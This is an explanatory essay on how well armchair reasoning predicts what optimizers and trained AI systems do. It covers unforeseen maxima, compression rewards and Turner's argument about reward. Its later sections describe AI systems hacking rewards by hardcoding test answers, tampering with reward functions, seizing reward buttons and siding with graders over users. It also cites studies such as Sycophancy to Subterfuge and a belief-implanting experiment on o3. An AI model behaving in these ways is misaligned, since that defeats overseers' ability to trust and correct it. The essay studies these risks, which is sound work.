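# How reliable is human intuition about what an optimizer would actually do

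## What it means to predict an optimizer

An optimizer is any process that selects options for their high scores on some quantity, called its objective. Examples include the algorithm that trains a chatbot, natural selection, and a program that plans delivery routes. People often have to judge an objective before the optimizer runs, and they usually do this by imagining what would score highest and expecting the optimizer to do that. A forecast made this way, without running or computing anything, is an armchair prediction. Designers of AI systems rely on these predictions when they choose objectives for machines that don't exist yet, and biologists and mathematicians make them too.

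Suppose someone proposes "produce smiles" as the goal of a very capable machine and predicts that the machine will make people happy. They reason that happy people smile, and that making people happy seems likely to produce more smiles than any other method they can think of.

Bill Hibbard proposed something close to this in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing. Hibbard expected these machines to have "unconditional love for all humans". He also warned against using a single number such as average human happiness, because that might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, and he saw a danger in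 machines that wanted human company when the humans would rather be alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, predicted instead that Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, and *Magical Categories* (2008) defends that prediction. The two men were considering different option sets, or collections of options. The set a person considers can be much smaller than the set open to the optimizer. The maximum is the highest-scoring option in the optimizer's set. Smiles here are a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designer wants. A proxy is dangerous when it has an unforeseen maximum, which outscores everything the designer considered but is much worse by the designer's own values.

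The forecast about smiles also conflates three questions. The first is which option scores highest on the objective. The answer depends only on the objective and the options available, and in principle someone could calculate it. The second is which option a real search will reach with limited time and a particular starting point. The third is what a system trained on the objective will pursue afterwards, in situations that training never covered.

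Yudkowsky describes a machine whose behavior changes as it becomes more capable, even though its objective stays the same. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the machine has exactly Hibbard's concept of a human smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it looks like a success. Anyone who watched it only at this stage would see the original forecast come true. Once it has superhuman intelligence and its own nanotechnology, it can fix a face into a permanent smile and make copies. Training could also leave the machine pursuing something other than smiles. A system rewarded for making people smile might end up with a habit of telling jokes or agreeing with everybody.

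### Rewards and updates

Many of the disputes over these questions concern reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that determines what it does in each situation. In the basic loop described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the policy picks again. A reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome, and the aim is to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

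Usually that sum is discounted, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives on the eighth step adds 10 × 0.95⁷, or about 7.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a thermostat as a small example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes the thermostat learns a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it. A person could predict this well without running the training, since there is only one number to read and two actions to choose from.

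A policy learns through many repeated updates to its parameters. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) works through a single update, which makes an action more likely in the same state if it led to a return of +1 and less likely if the return was −1. The update works on actions the policy has tried and doesn't compare their returns with the maximum possible. An action the policy never tries therefore gets no credit, however high its return would have been.

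### Rewards learned from people

For a chatbot, nobody knows how to write down a reward function that captures a good answer. Developers therefore train a second neural network, the reward model, to supply the number. Lambert describes the standard recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between the scores is turned into a probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

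P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't affect them. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

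The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method later models followed, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts and used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

A reward model is a proxy twice over. The raters' choices stand in for what users want, and the network's scores stand in for the raters' choices. Push too hard on the scores and true quality stops rising or falls, which is overoptimization. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and the penalty changes what the maximum is. Lambert derives the best possible policy under the combined objective:

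new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.5, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 7.4. An answer that the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is extremely high. So a person who predicts that the trained model will write whatever text the reward model scores highest has maximized a different objective from the one in use.

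### When the three answers differ

A classroom exercise shows how much the result of a search can differ from the maximum. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), students edit the rewards in a small grid world where an agent should walk to a goal and avoid pits. If they make a pit worth +5, the agent ends up in a pit in ten runs out of ten. This does not show that the pit is the maximum, though it may look like reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

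The best policy is to walk to the goal, which an exact calculation values at 6.38, compared with about 4.0 for the pit. These figures fit a goal worth 10, a pit worth 5, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step before the last. The goal is eight steps away, so discounting reduces its 10 to about 6.98, and the penalties subtract about 0.60. The pit is four steps away, so its 5 falls to about 4.29, and the penalties subtract about 0.29. The agent explored too little and settled too early on the nearer reward. Someone who reasoned carefully from the written rewards would have identified the best policy correctly but mispredicted the agent's behavior every time.

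The pit becomes the true maximum only when its reward exceeds 7.774. An agent in the pit is then correctly maximizing a badly written reward, whereas at lower values its search has failed. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer can't distinguish them by watching the agent.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026), reinforcement learning most often converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A forecast of what training will produce must also specify when training stops. In the grid-world experiments of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), training stayed at inferior policies for long periods and then moved quickly to better ones. One inferior policy headed for the top left corner regardless of the state, while the optimal policy moved to the goal wherever it was.

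*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) splits the shortfall into two gaps. The first is between the best possible policy and the best that training can reach, given how the system represents policies and how it explores. The second is between that reachable best and the policy training actually finds. Anyone who reasons only about the maximum assumes that both gaps are zero. For language models, the policy that training finds depends heavily on the starting model. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that, among the many policies that score well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model.

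It is harder to tell from the objective what a system will pursue after training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to meet lava, so her function has no term for it. In every place she considers, a function that penalized lava would produce the same behaviour. But when there is lava on the route, a robot that plans by her function drives straight into it.

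Alice's robot uses the reward function to choose its actions, but a trained policy may not contain a reward function at all. Training updates leave the policy with a set of habits, and many different sets can earn the same reward in training but produce different behavior in other situations. Researchers disagree about how often training produces reward-seeking, where a system chooses actions because they raise its reward, even when that leaves the task undone.

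The method of training can matter as much as the task, so a description of the task may not be enough to predict what a trained model will do. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to follow written routes through city streets by choosing moves such as north or east, and were then tested with left and right instead. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed test from 80.8% to 91.8%. Training on worked examples cut it from 80.8% to 1.3%, although it improved performance on the original version.

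### How much a prediction gets right

Armchair predictions also differ in how specific they are. A person can correctly predict only that something will go wrong, or also the kind of failure, or even its exact form.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine trained to recognize smiles would count tiny molecular smiley faces as smiles. Hibbard argued that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would recognize human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered that the machine has to learn what a smile is from examples. If those examples are pictures of smiles, contrasted with pictures of frowns, cats and boats, a category that includes molecular smiley faces fits them as well as one that excludes them. Which category the machine learns depends on how it generalizes. If Yudkowsky is right, the objective itself was uncertain, so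 nobody could be sure what would maximize it.

Eleven years after the proposal, Hibbard conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that it would fail, though he still rejected the smiley-face prediction. He wrote that the true error was that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He and his critic now agree that the design would fail, and arguably on the kind of failure, since both predict that the machine would make the rewarded signal easy to produce without achieving what the designer cared about. They disagree on the exact form, and neither prediction has been tested because nobody has built the machine.

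Some general claims are deliberately made at the middle level. *Edge instantiation*, an article on AI alignment, says that for many kinds of problem the maximum tends to lie at an extreme edge of the possible solutions and to look to the designer like a very unnatural version of what they asked for. A designer who accepts this can expect an extreme solution but can't predict which one.

Predictions at these levels deserve different amounts of credit. "Something will go wrong" is easy to say, and a person who says it about every objective will often be right, so it counts for little without a record of the objectives that person expected to work. Predicting the kind of failure is more useful because engineers then know what to test for. Predicting the exact form is much harder to do by luck, but a wrong prediction at this level also proves the least, since the designer may still have had good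 reason to worry.

There are three competing views on how far to trust intuitive predictions about optimizers. The first is that people overlook options they dislike, so the real maximum is often worse than the one they picture. The second is that people mispredict trained systems when they reason about maxima, because training may not reach the maximum or produce a system that aims at it. The third is that small experiments are a better guide than imagination to what optimizers will do.

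## The case that people overlook the options they dislike

When people imagine what would score highest on an objective, they can compare only the options that come to mind. Yudkowsky argues that these options are a biased sample, because human minds look for things worth doing. A person who wonders how to produce smiles thinks of jokes, holidays and cures for diseases, so whichever option seems to produce the most smiles will be something nice. An optimizer's search doesn't filter out the options people dislike. If Yudkowsky is right, designers will consistently expect better behavior than they get. Thinking for longer doesn't help much if the extra ideas pass through the same filter.

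Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, puts the problem in symbols. U is the objective and V stands for the designer's own values. The designer considers a set of policies, Π_N, and finds that π₁ has the highest expected U among them. Since π₁ is also good by V, the designer concludes that a machine maximizing U will be beneficial. But the machine searches a larger set, Π_M, which contains π₁ and also a policy π₀ that the designer never considered. An unforeseen maximum exists when all three of these hold:

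π₁ = the policy in Π_N with the highest expected U

π₀ = the policy in Π_M with the highest expected U

expected V of π₀ ≪ expected V of π₁

The designer may have compared the policies in Π_N correctly. But adding options to a set can only raise its highest U or leave it unchanged, and the policy with the new highest U can have any value of V. The designer's list is also likely to be tiny. If it held ten options drawn at random from a million, the chance that it included the best one would be 1 in 100,000. Designers don't draw at random, so the actual chance depends on whether their intuition leads them towards high U or only towards high V.

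### A reward for compression

Arbital's main example is a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter descriptions from which it could rebuild the record. Whenever its compressor improves, the agent receives a curiosity reward:

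reward = bits the old compressor needs − bits the new compressor needs

Schmidhuber's agent earns a reward when it learns to compress the same history of observations into less space. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would earn it a large reward, because a short formula replaces many separate observations of falling apples. Sitting in a dark room earns it almost nothing, since it soon predicts the room perfectly. Watching a screen of white noise earns it nothing, because no compressor can shorten the noise. The reward comes from data with regularities that the agent hasn't found yet but can learn. Schmidhuber argues that science, art, music and jokes all supply such data, and describes them as by-products of the drive to compress.

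Schmidhuber spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, where, according to Arbital, he proposed compression gain as the best and most moral objective for an AI. Yudkowsky objected in the question period, and he recounts the exchange in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group he founded. He told Schmidhuber that an AI would score much higher by instead building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveals the key.

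Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The output looks like noise, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the key appears, the agent can replace them with the key and a short program that regenerates the stream, perhaps 10,000 bits altogether, which saves about 990,000 bits. The device then picks a new key and starts again, and the agent never gets bored because it can't predict the next key. In Schmidhuber's own examples, this amounts to repeatedly turning white noise into a dark room. Physicists can't repeat their discoveries this way, since they can discover the law of gravity only once.

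The agent can't save more bits than it has received, as long as the compressor never does worse than storing its data raw. The device gets close to this limit because almost every bit it emits is first stored at full length and then compressed away. To do much better, the agent would need more incoming data. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, therefore expects such an agent to appropriate resources and build artifacts of this kind.

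How much the agent gains also depends on how it scores descriptions. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits a similar objection to Steve Rayhawk and works through it. A generator expands a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random. The agent stores the sequence, later reads the seed, and from then on needs to store only the seed and the short generator program. Each extra bit of seed doubles the sequence, so the saving has no upper limit.

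An agent that counts only the length of its programs would gain nothing from this. Before it sees the seed, it can already use a program that stores the start of the sequence and tries every possible seed until one matches. This program is about as short as the seed, though it would take extremely long to run. Looks also considers an agent that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, which is one of the measures in Schmidhuber's appendix, and estimates that the seed would then save at most about log n bits. Trying all 2ⁿ seeds takes roughly n × 2ⁿ steps, which adds n + log n to the total. Even an agent that knows the seed needs about 2ⁿ steps to write out the sequence, which adds n, so knowing the seed saves only the difference.

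Looks still concludes that the problem is real for agents with too little computing power to try every seed, which are the agents Schmidhuber had in mind. Looks suggests weighting compression by the importance of the data, so that faces and books count but pseudorandom strings don't, though this would require someone to specify in advance which data matter.

The example fits Schmidhuber's own writing less well. He keeps the curiosity reward separate from external reward, suggests adding the two, and writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve external problems. An agent with both rewards would have to weigh the encrypting device against its other tasks. He also explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful. The claim that he called the objective the most moral one comes from his critics. In an earlier paper, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective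 Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he wrote that intelligent agents "function or should function" this way, which is a recommendation but hardly a moral theory. He has not given up the idea. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), Herrmann and Schmidhuber use expected compression progress to choose what a self-improving system should learn from next, a narrower role than serving as a machine's only goal.

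### Why a designer would miss it

Yudkowsky's main explanation, in his essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism* on Read the Sequences, is that the brain generates solutions that rank high in its owner's preferences. It has to skip nearly all the bad ones, or it would never finish. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, doesn't consider dynamite. People make mistakes when they use the same search to predict a process that doesn't share their preferences. Some biologists before 1966 expected predators to restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, much as a sensible tribe might agree to have fewer children. It didn't occur to them that animals might breed freely and eat each other's young, as Michael Wade's laboratory beetles later did.

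This explanation is too strong if it means that people can think only of options they like. Chess players have to look for their opponent's best move, which is usually the one they least want to see. They do this by deliberately taking the opponent's perspective, a step that a designer who feels warmly towards a machine may never take. Some perspectives are also easier to take than others. People can readily imagine an opponent who wants to win or a machine that hates them, but no human has ever wanted the largest possible number of smile-shaped objects.

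The reply also leaves out that a chess player can go through the legal moves one by one, since the rules usually allow only a few dozen, while no such list exists for ways of producing smiles. Still, the reply makes the supposed blind spot look more like a habit, which designers might break by asking what they would do if they were paid per smile and cared about nothing else.

Both designers in these examples did find unpleasant options. Hibbard noticed that rewarding average happiness might favor the deaths of unhappy people. Schmidhuber's 1990 curiosity system rewarded prediction errors, and in 1991 he pointed out that such a system could fixate on noise, which always produces errors. He switched the reward to improvements in prediction. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the current name for the fixation on noise, the noisy TV problem, which refers to an agent that gets stuck watching static.

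Perhaps people overlook options because they are strange, not because they are disliked. In everyday experience, molecule-sized objects don't solve ordinary problems, so a person looking for ways to produce smiles never considers them. The record of Hibbard and Schmidhuber fits this explanation better. All four options were unwelcome, but the designers found the familiar ones (deaths and television static) and missed the strange ones (molecular smiley faces and a device that encrypts zeros). Four options from two people can't settle the matter, especially since a critic chose two of them. An experiment could separate the explanations by including options that are strange but pleasant. If people overlook those just as often, dislike isn't the cause, and imagining a hostile machine won't help designers much.

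A simpler possibility is that designers hardly search at all. They notice that science improves compression and conclude that a machine with a reward for compression will do science. That conclusion requires that no other available option scores higher than science, but they have shown only that science scores higher than doing nothing. Schmidhuber likewise explains how physics, music and jokes each produce compression progress, but he doesn't compare them with other sources of it. He writes that a good learner will find or create data with unknown but learnable regularities, which is a fair description of what the encrypting device does. In his defense, much of the paper is about why humans enjoy these things, and people can enjoy music even if it isn't the best source of compression progress.

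Nothing is ever more important to a maximizer than its objective. People who stop early may also picture the machine treating its objective as a hobby, making some smiles and then doing something else.

Yudkowsky and his allies report that designers put up a lot of resistance even after a critic names a better-scoring option. Stopping the search early doesn't fully explain this resistance, which they attribute to the human habit of arguing for a favored plan. For example, an employee who wants a raise tells the boss that it will help the project. Yudkowsky thinks humans evolved to make such arguments and to believe them, because sincere people persuade better. A designer who likes π₁ will therefore look for reasons why it serves U, and will treat π₀ as an attack. Arbital adds that some people are so attached to a noble goal that they hear "a machine that maximized only this would be terrible"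 as a criticism of the goal itself.

Resistance could come from motivated reasoning or from honest disagreement. Hibbard, for instance, gave a reason for rejecting the smiley faces. Critics may be biased too, since somebody who has argued for years that simple objectives lead to disaster also has a favored answer and will be quick to see why π₀ scores well. We can't tell which option has the higher U from people's motives, but for compression we can tell by counting bits.

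### Why the missed options tend to be extreme

Overlooking options matters more if they differ from the ones people considered, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell has given a reason to expect that they will. In a sentence that Soares quotes, Russell writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

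Soares applies this to smiles by imagining three quantities: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. The objective includes only the number, but larger objects use up material that could have gone into more smiles. If the machine has 7,000 kilograms of material, it could support 100 people who weigh 70 kilograms each, make 70,000 dolls of 100 grams, or make 7 billion specks of one milligram. Every tenfold cut in size multiplies the score by ten, so the best size is the smallest possible. Moral worth is lost as the objects shrink, because a one-milligram speck isn't a person.

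A second calculation shows what can happen to V as U rises. Suppose a machine has ten units of effort and spends s of them on smiles and the rest on everything else people need. Let U = s and V = s × (10 − s).

| Effort on smiles (s) | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Up to s = 5, more smiles make things better, so a weak optimizer looks like a success. But in this example, maximizing U gives a V of zero, which is worse than the average of about 17 from choosing s at random.

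A maximum is guaranteed to lie at an extreme only in special cases. In linear programming, where the objective and the limits are all linear, some corner of the allowed region always attains the maximum if there is one. Soares extends this to other goals "for intuitively similar reasons", but this is an analogy, not a proof. If U were √s + √(10 − s), its maximum would be at the even split. An omitted variable also has to compete with the objective for resources before optimization would push it to an extreme. The color of the factory walls has no effect on the number of smiles, so maximizing smiles wouldn't push it either way. Designers can therefore check which things people care about are missing from the objective and use resources that could raise the score.

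Capping the score doesn't necessarily help. *Edge instantiation* describes a machine that has to fill a cauldron and scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise. The machine can't be certain that the cauldron is full. It might raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. That adds 0.0009 to its expected score, so a maximizer builds the copies. A penalty of more than 0.0009 for the effort would reverse the decision, but the designer would have to remember to include it and set it correctly.

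Forbidding one bad option is also not enough. In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that would produce smiles by giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. After an upgrade, the machine plans to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, which doesn't count as administering a drug. Similarly, if the designer bans s = 10 in the table, the machine can choose s = 9.9, where V is only 0.99.

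### What the critic still has to prove

Yudkowsky's encrypting device is an armchair prediction too. He says of it in the talk that "that was the maximum", but by his own argument he can't know this, since he can't search the whole set of options any more than Schmidhuber can. He makes a similar point about chess in the same talk, saying that nobody can predict the exact moves of a much stronger program without being able to play that well, but it's easy to predict that the program will win. A powerful maximizer of compression would probably do something that neither man has described.

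A critic can refute a designer's forecast without finding the maximum, though. One available option with a higher U than π₁ is enough to show that a maximizer won't choose π₁, and comparing two scores correctly is much easier than making a correct claim about every possible option. To predict a disaster, the critic must also rule out that the true maximum is better by V than the critic's π₀. That requires both the argument about extremes and the claim that human values are too complicated for a simple objective to capture. Soares assumes the second claim without arguing for it.

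The published examples also come from critics who were looking for failures, so they can't show how often designers get the maximum wrong. Designers sometimes get it right because they can consider every option the optimizer has. The designer of a thermostat, for example, has only two actions to consider.

A critic must also show that π₀ belongs to the optimizer's set of options. Molecular smiley faces require nanotechnology that nobody has. The encrypting device is far more realistic, since any laptop can encrypt a million zeros and print the key a minute later. But an agent that learns by trial and error would have to try this before it could earn a reward for it. If the agent already gets a steady reward from reading physics papers, it may never build the device.

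## The case that trained systems do not go to the maximum

An agent that learns by trial and error may never build Yudkowsky's encrypting device, even if the device would score highest. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues more broadly in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that someone who knows exactly which option earns the most reward still knows very little about what a trained system will pursue. He was responding to people, including Yudkowsky, who he thought assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition.

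Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. In his example, a reward optimizer would rather have the brain's reward signal without pizza than eat pizza without the signal. High reward alone doesn't show that an agent meets this definition, because in ordinary training the agent gets reward by doing the task. The test is a little awkward when applied to people. Turner admits in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, though he doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

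### What reward does to a network

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. During training, reward changes the network. It makes some kinds of action more likely in some kinds of situation.
2. Each change builds on whatever the network was already doing when the reward came.
3. Early in training the network is dealing with the task and not with reward, so training strengthens its ways of dealing with the task.
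4. By the time the system understands reward, it has other goals, and it can foresee that chasing reward would change them.

Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, though they may have weaker, secondary values about it.

Turner illustrates this with a robot that puts trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the processing the network was just doing, which concerned trash, cans and arm movements. Turner sees no more reason for the update to strengthen thoughts about the button than thoughts about a blue wall that happens to be in the room. The wall is also present at every reward, yet nobody expects the robot to become obsessed with blue walls. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can work out that pressing it would reinforce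 button-pressing and leave less trash in the can, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

Some steps are more secure than others. The claim that reward changes the network is close to a description of the algorithm, although Turner corrected his wording in November 2022 because he had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which isn't true in general. The claim about early training is a guess about what a network represents, and the last step holds only if that guess is right.

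A small calculation shows how much an update depends on what the policy already does. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, and training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of A. If p is the probability of A, the average policy-gradient step is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (reward for A − reward for B)

If a robot picks up trash half the time for a reward of 1 and otherwise does nothing for a reward of 0, its step towards picking up trash is 0.25. If a second robot normally picks up trash for a reward of 1 but once in a million tries presses the button itself for a reward of 100, its step towards pressing the button is about 0.0001. That is about 2,500 times smaller, even though the reward for pressing the button is 100 times as large as the reward for picking up trash. In 100,000 tries, the second robot has only about a 10% chance of pressing the button at all.

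The same formula shows where the argument could fail. The step grows with p, so a robot that stumbles on the button a few times early on could quickly form a habit of pressing it. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can model what pressing it would do. That is sensible, but it makes his conclusion depend on how a particular system explores.

Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms find an optimal policy. Turner discusses one of these, value iteration, which keeps an estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If human learning worked this way, he writes, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world for the high reward from cocaine. The guarantee requires the algorithm to take every state into account. An agent in the real world can't do this through experience,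 because trying every action at least once would soon destroy it.

### Planners and selection

Some systems do plan towards reward. The robot that drove into lava in Hadfield-Menell's example uses its written reward function every time it chooses a route, so working out what would maximize that function predicts the robot's behavior well. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its makers and then seize control of its reward forever, but he says that, as far as he knows, no real training method approaches AIXI as it improves.

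In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. This excludes much of reinforcement learning, but not the training of language models, where developers mostly use policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO.

Critics also point out that researchers keep the training runs and algorithms that earn high reward and drop the others, so it seems that reward maximizers should win in the end. Turner accepts that this selection happens, but argues that it equally favors anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection equally favors agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness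 and did not produce animals that aim at it.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this kind of selection into mathematical form. They show that traits of a language model change during reinforcement learning according to the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form this is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness ÷ average fitness

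Suppose a model writes 100 answers and half are correct. Thirty of the correct answers and ten of the wrong ones mention the grader, the process that scores the answers. If training kept only the correct answers, the share mentioning the grader would rise from 40% to 60%, although nobody rewarded mentioning it. In tests on models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes. This supports Turner's point that selection for reward also spreads traits that accompany it. But it gives no assurance about which traits will spread, and thinking about the grader could be one of them.

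The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways to predict how much a model will gain on some part of its reward during reinforcement learning. The first uses the model's ceiling before training, meaning the maximum it reaches when given several attempts. The second uses how common a behavior already is in the starting model and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. With one constant fitted on a single training run, the second method's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs and did better than the ceiling alone. The same method predicted whether a given misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. This strongly supports the view that reasoning about maxima mispredicts training. However, the method doesn't help someone relying on intuition alone, because its inputs have to be measured from the model.

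A third objection is that a system can fall short of the maximum and still be dangerous. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that a system with no interest in reward might still want control of its reward button, to stop anyone from changing its goals. Turner doesn't claim otherwise. He concludes that researchers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximize and instead study which goals training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes motivations close to reward-seeking that are at least as plausible but carry different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains how systems that care about performing well in training and evaluations could end up disempowering humanity.

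### What Turner changed

Language models later began to hack their rewards often, for example by writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. People asked Turner whether this refuted his argument. He drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had been wrong, then decided that they hadn't been. His essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, say by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. A model that hardcodes test answers has found an unintended way to do the task, but it may not be pursuing the reward signal itself.

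Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-seeking from reward hacking differently, by asking whether the model reasons about what would earn a high reward. A model might notice that it could hardcode the tests but solve the problem honestly because it decides a grader would probably catch it, in which case it seeks reward without hacking. A simple game-playing agent that finds an exploit is reward hacking without seeking reward, since it has no concept of reward. Counting hacks therefore can't show how many systems seek reward.

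Meinke calls it reward-seeking when a model hardcodes the tests because it expects a higher score. For Turner, that depends on why the model wants the score. If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning, this might show that it values reward. It might also be loose wording, imitation of what people have written about AI, or part of a plan in which reward serves some other goal.

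Turner has withdrawn one argument he made in 2022. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it started early in training, when the system wouldn't yet know what reward was. That may be true of a robot that starts with an empty network. But a language model has read about reward, and about machines that chase it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first update. This is a large concession, because the third step of his argument assumed that such thoughts were absent. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did. He also worries that models have learned a stereotype of smart AI systems as reward maximizers and may act it out.

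He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has written tests for this prediction. One requires a published result in which a system trained with standard reinforcement learning must choose between doing the task and getting a higher reward signal, and chooses the signal more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The system must also try to influence the signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A stricter test requires evidence that the behavior didn't come from training text about AI, such as a replication in a model trained without any such text.

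These criteria are harder to meet than the pizza test. For example, a system that reliably dropped its task to please a grader, without ever interfering with the grading, would be a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition but wouldn't count against the prediction.

### Tests on language models

The best-known evidence for Turner's side concerns reward tampering, where a system alters the mechanism that computes its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken. He would expect this of a system that isn't trying to get reward. But a model can also choose its actions to raise its score without changing the scoring code, and a count of tampering would not include those cases.

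Models do tamper with their reward when training reinforces it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with built-in loopholes, one involving reward tampering. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes. This fits Turner's account fairly well, since reward strengthens behavior the model has tried.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible". It found that models can generalize from simple gaming to tampering, but at low rates and only in artificial settings. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and isn't a probability. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before the experiment that bears most directly on Turner's claim.

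That experiment comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trying to please its grader behaves identically to one trying to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell the two apart, the team changed what the models believed about the grader. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the procedure in detail.

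The team trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks, according to which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better. The documents described what each party wanted and avoided describing how AI systems respond, so that the models couldn't simply copy the behavior. The measure is

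grader gap = how often the model uses style A when the grader wants A and users want B − how often it uses A when the grader wants B and users want A

If the gap is positive, the model sides with the grader.

The documents include an opposing party because, in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models shifted by about the same amount whichever party it was. Their written reasoning showed why. One model, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that a fictional European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. This inference no longer explains the result when two parties conflict. The team checked the new method on three models it had trained to please users, the grader or the leadership, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time.

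They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

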